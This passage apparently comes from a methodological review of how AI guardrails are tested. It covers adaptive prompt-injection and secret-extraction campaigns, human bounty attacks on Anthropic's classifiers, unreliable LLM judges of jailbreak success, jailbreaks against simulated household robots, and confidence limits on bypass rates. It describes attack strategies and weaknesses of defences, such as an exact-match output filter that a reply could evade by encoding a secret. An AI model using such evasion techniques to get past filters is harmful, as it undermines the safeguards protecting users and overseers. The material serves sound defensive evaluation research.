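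These results make unfamiliar style at least as plausible an explanation as contamination, though they come from probes and don't show what happened inside Qwen3Guard. A developer who keeps test prompts secret prevents memorisation, but would still measure too low a bypass rate if the prompts were in a familiar style. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark of 18 defences, similarly found large differences between styles of jailbreak, and found that simple baselines did about as well as many advanced defences on unfamiliar attacks.

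### What an adaptive test has to specify

A new prompt is still a fixed test, because its author finishes it before the guardrail responds. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the defence's response to change the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences. According to Fomin's summary, they argue that fixed tests overstate robustness.

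Suppose the bookshop hires a tester, who fails to get a single ending out of the assistant. The shop needs to know four things before it can interpret that result:

- **Access.** The tester may have only the public chat window, or may also know how the guardrail works or have a copy of it to study.
- **Feedback.** After each attempt, the tester may see a bare refusal, the assistant's full reply, or the guard model's score.
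- **Budget.** Ten attempts in an afternoon and 10,000 attempts over a month are very different tests.
- **Stopping rule.** The test may end at the first hint of an ending, at a complete plot summary, or when the budget runs out.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show how much the budget matters in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave a chatbot three secret credentials, and a second language model tried to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages per round and used the results to write the next ten. Each reply received a leak score between 0 and 1, with 0.30 for every secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or copied instructions. A campaign ended after 500 rounds or when a reply's score reached 0.9, which normally means that the reply contained all three secrets.

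The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. With no defence, the chatbot revealed everything within the first 25 rounds. None of the five defences in the table had reached 0.9 by then, but all did later.

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening of user messages by fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | 49 |
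| Tags that mark user messages as data | 84 |
| Instructions that rank the developer above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |

All five defences would have passed a test of 25 rounds. Three would have failed a test of 100 rounds, and all five would have failed one of 300. The last defence leaked once in its first 250 attacks, with a score of 0.05. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped, so a low early score was a poor predictor of how long a defence would last. Deep and colleagues ran one long campaign for each of these defences, so the order might change in a repeat.

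The attacking system got more informative feedback than a real attacker would. Its score came from comparing each reply with the true secrets, so the score showed when a reply contained one. A real attacker would have to guess whether a credential in a reply was genuine.

### The output filter that held

Two of the nine configurations never leaked. Both included an output filter, ordinary software that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran both configurations three more times for 500 rounds and again recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. They conclude from the absence of leaks that developers should enforce security in application code and not rely on the model under attack.

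The test could hardly have found a leak, because both the filter and the scoring looked for exact matches with the hidden text. If the chatbot had encoded a credential or spelled it out with spaces, the filter would have passed the reply and the scoring would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Their result shows that the filter reliably blocked exact copies over thousands of attempts, but it doesn't show that the chatbot never revealed the secrets in another form.

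Another of their results complicates the claim that only output filtering held. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Each leaked secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of those replies can have contained one. By the standard applied to the output filter, this combination also protected all three credentials. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

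An exact-match filter needs a list of what to protect. It suits passwords, which have one correct spelling. Developers can often avoid the problem, though, by keeping passwords out of the model's instructions. The filter is much less useful against harmful advice. The bookshop could block every reply that names the murderer, but the assistant could still give the ending away by saying the victim's brother did it.

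### Prompt-injection defences against six adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AI agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and travel booking and may come across planted instructions. The fixed test used five known types of injection on 420 cases. The adaptive test used six automated methods that revised the injection based on the agent's behaviour. Four of these were limited to between 80 and 260 queries per case. The attackers could not inspect the model's weights but were assumed to know how the defence worked.

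The table gives attack success rates for agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. "Highest" is the rate for the attack that worked best against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed, highest | Adaptive, highest | Adaptive, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifies retrieved text | 31.2% | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifies retrieved text | 5.7% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
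| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a second, masked run | 6.0% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders before and after retrieved text | 25.5% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the agent's model to ignore planted instructions | 4.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| RETA | Trains the agent's model to check each action against the user's task | 3.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

PIGuard did very well on the fixed test, but adaptive attackers succeeded about as often against it as against an undefended agent. Averaged over the seven existing defences in the study, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% on the fixed test to 41.8% with adaptive attackers. For agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

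Adaptation explains only part of the increase. Because adaptive attacks are expensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in them. The highest success rate against the undefended agent also rose, by 11 points, even though there was no defence to get around. The choice of cases and more persistent attackers could therefore account for roughly half of the average 20-point rise, but they could not plausibly account for PIGuard's 44-point rise. To isolate the effect of adaptation, the researchers would have to run the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases.

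With so few cases, each success adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate. The 95% confidence interval for PIGuard's 50% runs from about 35% to 65%. The highest rate for any one method also understates how often an attacker who tried all six could succeed. Against RETA, for example, the six methods had seven successes in total. If each was in a different case, such an attacker would succeed in 17.5% of cases instead of 7.5%.

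He and colleagues argue that the older defences fail because they judge whether the retrieved text looks like an injection, and an attacker can reword the text so that it doesn't. Their own method, RETA, trains the agent to reason before each action about whether that action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change. In the first stage of training, an attacking model generates injections and earns rewards for succeeding and for using strategies unlike its earlier ones. The second stage trains the agent on the successful injections, with rewards for ignoring the injection, finishing the user's task and reasoning correctly.

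Variety in the training attacks appears to matter. When the researchers rewarded an attacking model only for success, it settled on two templates. Training the agent on those made it more vulnerable to one unfamiliar kind of injection, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA had the lowest average success rate on both models, but its lead over MetaSecAlign was much smaller on Llama, at 3.75% against 5.00%, or nine successes against 12 in 240 attempts each. With the added reasoning, the Qwen agent took 11.3 seconds per workplace task instead of 4.4 when there was no attack. Under adaptive attack it completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. It failed some tasks because it refused to use retrieved information that they required. RETA's designers also chose the attack budgets, and an outside team with more time might find weaknesses that these attacks did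 not.

### A defence that reported holding up

PromptArmor is a defence that uses a general language model to find injected instructions in retrieved text, then deletes them so that the agent can carry on with its task. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the guardrail. Four known attacks had a combined success rate of 54.5% without the defence and 0% with it. The guardrail missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones.

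The researchers also checked for contamination by giving GPT-4.1 the beginning of each AgentDojo item and comparing its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to suggest that the model had memorised the item.

The adaptive test used an automated tool that revises injection templates based on how often they succeed. The tool was run once against undefended agents and once against agents protected by PromptArmor, and the five best templates from each run were kept.

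| Templates developed against | Success without PromptArmor | Success with PromptArmor | Contaminated texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agents | 70.5% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

An adaptive attacker should evade detection at least as often as one who has never seen the defence, if only by reusing the same templates. But the guardrail missed fewer of the templates developed against it than of those developed without it. The templates developed against it also worked much less well against undefended agents. This suggests that the tool had few successful attempts to improve on. That could be because PromptArmor is hard to evade or because the search was too limited. Shi and colleagues don't report how many attempts the tool made, so a reader can't tell which.

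The result shows that this particular tool could not easily get past the defence. It is weaker evidence than tests with six different attack methods and stated budgets would be, and no human attackers took part. He and colleagues did not include PromptArmor in their comparison, so their results neither confirm nor contradict its low rates.

### Paid human testing of Anthropic's classifiers

Automated attackers are limited to the methods their designers gave them, while people can invent new ones. Anthropic has therefore offered bounties for breaking its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field.

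*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first campaign, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

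One reported attack did seem to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the reply. Although they don't count this as a failure of the classifier, it would still have helped a real attacker, which is a reason to test the whole service.

The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone. On automated tests, the protected system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The added refusals and computing power were measured on this version, not on the prototype that people spent thousands of hours attacking, so the paper doesn't show that one system both resisted those attacks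 and kept refusals and computing power this low.

Cunningham and colleagues report on later campaigns against four systems, starting with their own version of the 2025 design. Participants now had eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

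| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Compute relative to first system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

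The four universal jailbreaks against the first system took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the participants' own estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

The final system uses much less compute, which is easy to measure, but it is less clear how much it reduces refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. However, their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two other systems in the table had lower rates than the final one.

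The improvement in security is uncertain because the counts are small. The final system had 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the first. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would still reveal one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't when one person spends days refining the same idea.

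Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, and showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes. The protected model changed too. Most of these changes should have made the later systems easier to attack, so they probably don't explain the lower rates, but they make the size of the improvement hard to judge.

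A bounty result also depends on who takes part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

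## How errors in judging outcomes distort bypass rates

Evaluators can test a guard model on its own by recording only whether it blocked each harmful input. Measuring an attack success rate also requires deciding whether the protected system's reply was harmful, and a large test produces more replies than people have time to read. Most researchers therefore use an automated judge, usually a language model that reads the request and the finished reply. This judge does not help protect the system, unlike the prompted judges described earlier.

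*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't begin with a known refusal phrase. That rule counts rambling and useless replies as successes. Language-model judges assess the reply's content, but their developers have mostly checked them on ordinary replies. A model under attack can write quite differently, so the judge faces a distribution shift too.

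### Human labels against automated judges

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal tested how well judges handle such replies. They attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and five methods, one of which was repeating the request unchanged. An automated judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work.

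By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the replies were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so about 78% of these StrongREJECT flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but it also reports that the higher ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.)

The study examines three kinds of shift. An attack shift occurs when adversarial prompts distort the replies, and a model shift occurs when the judge scores replies written in an unfamiliar model's style. A data shift occurs when the subject changes. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

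Four other judges classified a sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), when guessing would score 50%. The effects of the shifts depended on one another. For example, on replies to plain requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right for 45% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A new threshold would not have helped much. On the Llama model's replies, the AUROC of the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

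These figures don't show that judges are near chance on all replies, because the sample contained only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. StrongREJECT had therefore already misjudged every harmless reply in it. Mu tested the HarmBench classifier on 400 human-labelled replies, including refusals, and it was right 88.3% of the time. Most of the six judges in that study were also fairly accurate on a second set without refusals, so the absence of refusals alone probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy on the flagged replies.

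A judge can be accurate overall and still give a misleading attack success rate. Suppose a test produces 880 clear refusals, 30 harmful replies and 90 harmless replies that look harmful. The judge correctly labels every refusal as harmless but labels the rest at random, flagging 15 harmful replies and 45 harmless ones. It labels 94% of all replies correctly, but it reports a success rate of 6% when the true rate is 3%.

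### Which comparisons survive

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. If the true attack success rate is θ, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

When a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two defences, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 7. The judge understates the gap, but apart from sampling error it ranks the defences correctly.

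The ranking can be wrong if the judge reads one system's replies better than the other's, or even if it is equally accurate on both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.76 and 0.84 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 for the second. The paper also cites an earlier finding that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

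This casts doubt on small differences between defences, especially when a defence changes how the model writes. It also undermines comparisons between attacks that make different numbers of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless replies, an attack that collects 100 of them has a 76% chance of at least one false success, assuming independent errors. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a similar rate, with false successes in about 1.4% of replies to its 20 hardest prompts.

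One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, called Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the text. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of replies flagged by StrongREJECT that were really harmful. This adjustment removes false successes but can't restore missed ones, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had not flagged.

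Large differences on the same requests are more reliable. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that attaching an unrelated image to an encoded request made a defence much more effective. With one model, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 10%. They had three more judges score the stored replies. On one type of attack, the judges' rates differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they disagreed about partly completed code, but the image lowered the success rate under every judge. All four judges could be biased in the same direction, but the bias would have to be very large to produce a fall of 73 points.

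The tests of separate guard models by Bassani and Sanchez and by Kang and colleagues avoid this problem because their bypass rates come directly from the guard model's verdicts.

### Correcting for known errors

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

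*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge flags 80% of harmful replies (a sensitivity of 0.8), clears 90% of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.9), and reports a 20% attack success rate. The true rate is then (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 14.3%. In a test with 1,000 replies, about 143 are harmful. The judge flags 114 of those and 86 of the 857 harmless replies, for a total of 200.

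The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same reported rate and sensitivity, it is 20% at a specificity of 0.95 and zero at 0.80. If evaluators test the judge on 100 harmless replies and it labels 90 of them harmless, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. Over that interval, the corrected rate ranges from 5% to 19%.

The correction also needs a judge that does better than guessing. At chance level, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero. On a balanced sample, an accuracy of 57% makes the denominator 0.14, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about seven. The formula would be of little use on replies like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

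A reported rate of 0% may also be uninformative, because a judge that misses every harmful reply of some kind would report zero however many there were. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore bound the true rate without independent human labels.

### When the judge's errors change with the attack

Suppose evaluators measure the judge's error rates on replies to plain requests, then use them to correct the results for every type of attack. Suppose also that the judge often misses harmful instructions inside a story and often labels garbled replies to encoded requests as harmful.

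| Attack type | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.3% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Story | 30.0% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Encoding | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 32.5% | 32.1% |

The correction works for plain requests but fails for encoded requests and stories. A developer who relied on it would work on encoding first, even though stories are six times as likely to succeed.

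Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a real case in which two models answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

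The MLCommons judge described earlier shows a related problem. In the check against human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies, a specificity of 0.621. In the main test, it flagged only 11.1% of replies to plain requests, so the formula gives a negative estimate of the true rate. The replies in the check were presumably harder to judge than those in the main test, and the error rates from the check could not be used to correct the main test's results.

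### From a bypass to a physical hazard

As with the missed prompt injections described earlier, an instruction that gets past a guardrail may still do no harm. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both bypasses and actual harm for simulated household robots. They took 300 unsafe instructions, such as starting a fire, and altered them using five jailbreak methods. A language model planned the robots' actions.

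Here, the bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome occurs in the simulator. The table shows averages over the five attacks with GPT-4o as the planner. The figures are for text only, though several guardrails also have versions that process camera images.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
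|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| RoboGuard | The plan, against rules adapted to the scene | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 33.1% | 19.7% |
| MADRA | The instruction, through a debate between models | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, against rules written by a model | 7.2% | 5.8% |

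More than half of the unsafe instructions caused no hazard even without a guardrail. AgentSpec and RoboGuard had similar bypass rates, but hazards were about a third less common with RoboGuard.

Wang and colleagues attribute RoboGuard's low hazard rate to replanning, in which it rejects an unsafe plan and makes the agent write another. But replanning is an intervention, so by their definition those episodes should not count as bypasses. If RoboGuard had not intervened in 82.1% of episodes, it could have prevented hazards only in the other 17.9%, and the hazard rate could hardly have fallen below 29.8%. Wang and colleagues presumably counted at least some replanned episodes as bypasses.

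An intervention can also fail to prevent harm. Against one attack, RoboSafe had a bypass rate of 4.0% and a hazard rate of 4.4%, so some hazards must have occurred in episodes where it intervened. It also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

Disguising an instruction helped it get past the guardrail but made it less effective. Llama Guard missed 67.2% of instructions reworded to sound harmless and 37.8% of those given an invented context. The hazard rates for the two groups were much closer, at 24.8% and 21.0%.

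The hazard rates contain some judging errors. Where the test set specifies a harmful end state, a program compares it with the simulator's state. For the other tasks, GPT-4o reads the list of actions and decides whether the harm occurred. In the results above, GPT-4o therefore sometimes judged plans it had written.

### Better ways to score outcomes

Evaluators can have people label a random subsample of replies for each type of attack, then use the labels to adjust the judge's rate for that type. Suppose a judge flags 20% of 2,000 replies to role-play attacks. People label a random 200 of them and find 12% harmful, while the judge flags 22% of the same 200. Subtracting the 10-point difference from the judge's 20% gives an adjusted rate of 10%. This method doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors on every type of attack. Fiedler found that a refined version, which gives a poor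 judge less weight, was the most reliable of the methods tested. In the biology comparison, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

People have to label some of the replies that the judge passed, or evaluators can't estimate how many successful attacks it missed. This takes many labels when successes are rare. If 0.5% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains one on average. Evaluators can label a larger share of the flagged replies and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, but a few missed successes among the unflagged replies can still change the estimate considerably. People also disagree about borderline replies, so their labels contain errors too.

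A program can check some outcomes without reading the reply, such as whether a robot left the stove on or an agent sent a file to a stranger. But the program detects only what its author thought to check. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an injected instruction that makes an agent send a report to both the user's supervisor and the attacker. A program that checks only whether the supervisor received the report would record a success for the user and miss the leak. Harmful advice often leaves no end state for a program to check.

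Published scoring rules make the judge's task more specific. Mu compared six judges, using the same language model for the five that needed one. On the test set that included refusals, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which uses a written marking scheme, agreed 89.5% of the time. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worse. On the set without refusals, it was 85.5% accurate, compared with 77.9% for a judge that flagged nothing, and more than a third of the replies it flagged were not successful attacks. JADES's developers created one of the two test sets, but JADES also came first on the other. The version of StrongREJECT that Mu tested is different from the one that produced so many false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

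A scoring rule must also state how many attempts count as one test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) used one judge throughout and gave competing attacks of the same kind equal numbers of attempts. When plain harmful requests were sent to Vicuna, an older open model, the judge recorded success on 58% of requests within five attempts and 98% within 80. Without human labels, it is unclear how much of the increase came from harmful replies and how much from the judge having more chances to make a mistake.

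## How a confidence interval becomes a certificate

Even if evaluators label every outcome correctly, a test covers only a sample of the inputs a guardrail could receive. A guardrail that misses 2% of harmful requests has about a 13% chance of blocking all 100 in a test. A statistical certificate therefore gives an upper limit on the bypass rate, for inputs from a stated source, at a stated level of confidence. The limit is easy to calculate, but it is harder to run a test that satisfies the assumptions behind it.

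### Deriving the limit

The standard method is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose evaluators run *n* trials, and in each one the guardrail has the same chance θ of letting the harmful input through, whatever happened in the other trials. The number of bypasses, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials are bypasses. The evaluators see *k* bypasses and work out the upper limit as follows:

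1. Take a candidate rate *u* and add up the formula from 0 to *k*. This gives the chance of seeing *k* or fewer bypasses if *u* were the true rate.
2. Raise *u*. The chance falls, because a worse guardrail is less likely to do this well.
3. Stop at the rate U where the chance is exactly 5%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit.

With no bypasses, the sum has only one term, so (1 − U)^*n* = 0.05 and

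U = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 trials without a bypass, U is 2.95%. A common approximation when no bypasses occur is 3/*n*. One bypass in 100 trials raises U to 4.7%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems built from AI agents, proves that the method works for a lower limit, with any number of trials and any true rate. The same argument, with the direction reversed, applies to an upper limit. An upper limit falls below the true rate only when the test produces a count so low that the chance of getting that count or a lower one is under 5%. All such counts together occur less than 5% of the time, so the limit is too low in less than 5% of tests.

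The actual error rate is often much smaller, because bypasses come in whole numbers. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, even zero bypasses gives an upper limit of 2.95%, so the limit is never below the true rate.

### What the 95% refers to

As with the confidence intervals described earlier, the 95% describes the procedure. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting limits would be at or above the true rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same limit to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, notes that the 95% is not a probability for the rate itself.

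The difference can be large. Suppose a developer thinks a guardrail's bypass rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with equal probability. The chance of seeing no bypasses in 299 trials is 5% in the first case and 22% in the second. After such a result, the developer should still give the 1% rate a probability of about 18%, which is 5 / (5 + 22).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far clean tests should shift beliefs about the bypass rate. Halving the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate takes 138 clean prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts cut the odds by only 23%.

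The confidence level also accounts only for sampling error. Kaur says that conclusions about a system in use also require that the test inputs represent those it will receive and that good performance extend beyond the particular prompts tested. A guard model that had memorised the test prompts could get an excellent confidence limit without meeting either condition.

### The Wilson interval and the normal approximation

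Many published error bars use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. If *r* is the observed rate, the 95% interval is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

If the test finds no bypasses, *r* is zero and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the guardrail perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate θ instead of from *r*. It contains every θ for which *r* lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ.

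The table compares two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The counts of 1 and 20 are the requests that got past Llama Guard 3 8B in Bassani and Sanchez's tests, first in plain wording and then with the most effective of five kinds of typo.

| Bypasses in 100 trials | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
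| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often confidence intervals contain the true rate when they use the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

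The approximation is much worse at the low rates that matter for guardrails. If the true bypass rate is 1%, 100 trials produce no bypasses 37% of the time, and the approximation then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. A larger sample doesn't necessarily help if the true rate is lower too. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 trials also produce no bypasses 37% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions. The expected number of bypasses is a better guide than the number of trials to whether the approximation is safe to use.

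Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one, to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider unnecessarily wide. That is reasonable for estimating a rate, but a certificate has to limit the chance of passing a bad guardrail, and the Wilson interval does so only approximately. A one-sided 95% Wilson limit drops below 1% after 268 trials without a bypass, but a guardrail with a true bypass rate of 1% produces that result 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, uses Clopper–Pearson in its proof that the pass rule is sound, and Wilson in practice.

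### How many trials a claim needs

To show at 95% confidence that a bypass rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 trials with no bypass, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. If they use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead, they need 368 trials with no bypass for the 1% claim, because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

The 299-trial test rarely passes a bad guardrail, but it also fails many good ones. A guardrail with a true bypass rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, passes only about 22% of the time. Evaluators can improve its chances by running more trials and allowing a few bypasses. Each test in this table passes a guardrail with a true bypass rate of 1% no more than 5% of the time.

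| Bypasses allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99% |

Evaluators must choose a row before they see the results. Suppose they start with 299 trials, extend the test to 473 if they see a bypass, and extend it again to 628 (which allows two bypasses) if they see a second. A guardrail with a true bypass rate of 1% has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three stages, although each stage alone has an error rate of at most 5%. Other methods account for repeated looks at the data, and some of them work for tests that run continuously.

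For very rare failures, no practical number of trials is enough. Kaur calculates that for failure rates below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that the system has that rate rather than one half as high. A good attacker may provide better evidence. If an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Those success rates are illustrative, and a developer would need a way to estimate the real ones before relying on this argument.

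### Several perturbation types at once

A pooled test doesn't give a useful limit on the bypass rate for each perturbation type. If evaluators spread 299 trials evenly over ten types and see no bypasses, each type gets about 30 trials, enough to show only that its bypass rate is below 9.5%.

If ten separate tests each produce a 95% limit with a 5% chance of being too low, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the limits, so that each has a 0.5% chance of being too low and the chance that any is too low is at most 5%. Each type then needs 528 clean trials to show a rate below 1%, or 5,280 in all. The correction works even if the ten results are related, so evaluators can use the same 528 requests for every type.

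The developer may not need the correction for a single all-or-nothing claim. Suppose each of the ten types must pass its own 299-trial test before the developer claims that all ten rates are below 1%. If any type's rate is 1% or more, that type has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of making a false claim is at most 5%. A developer who publishes ten separate limits, or certifies only the types that passed, does need the correction.

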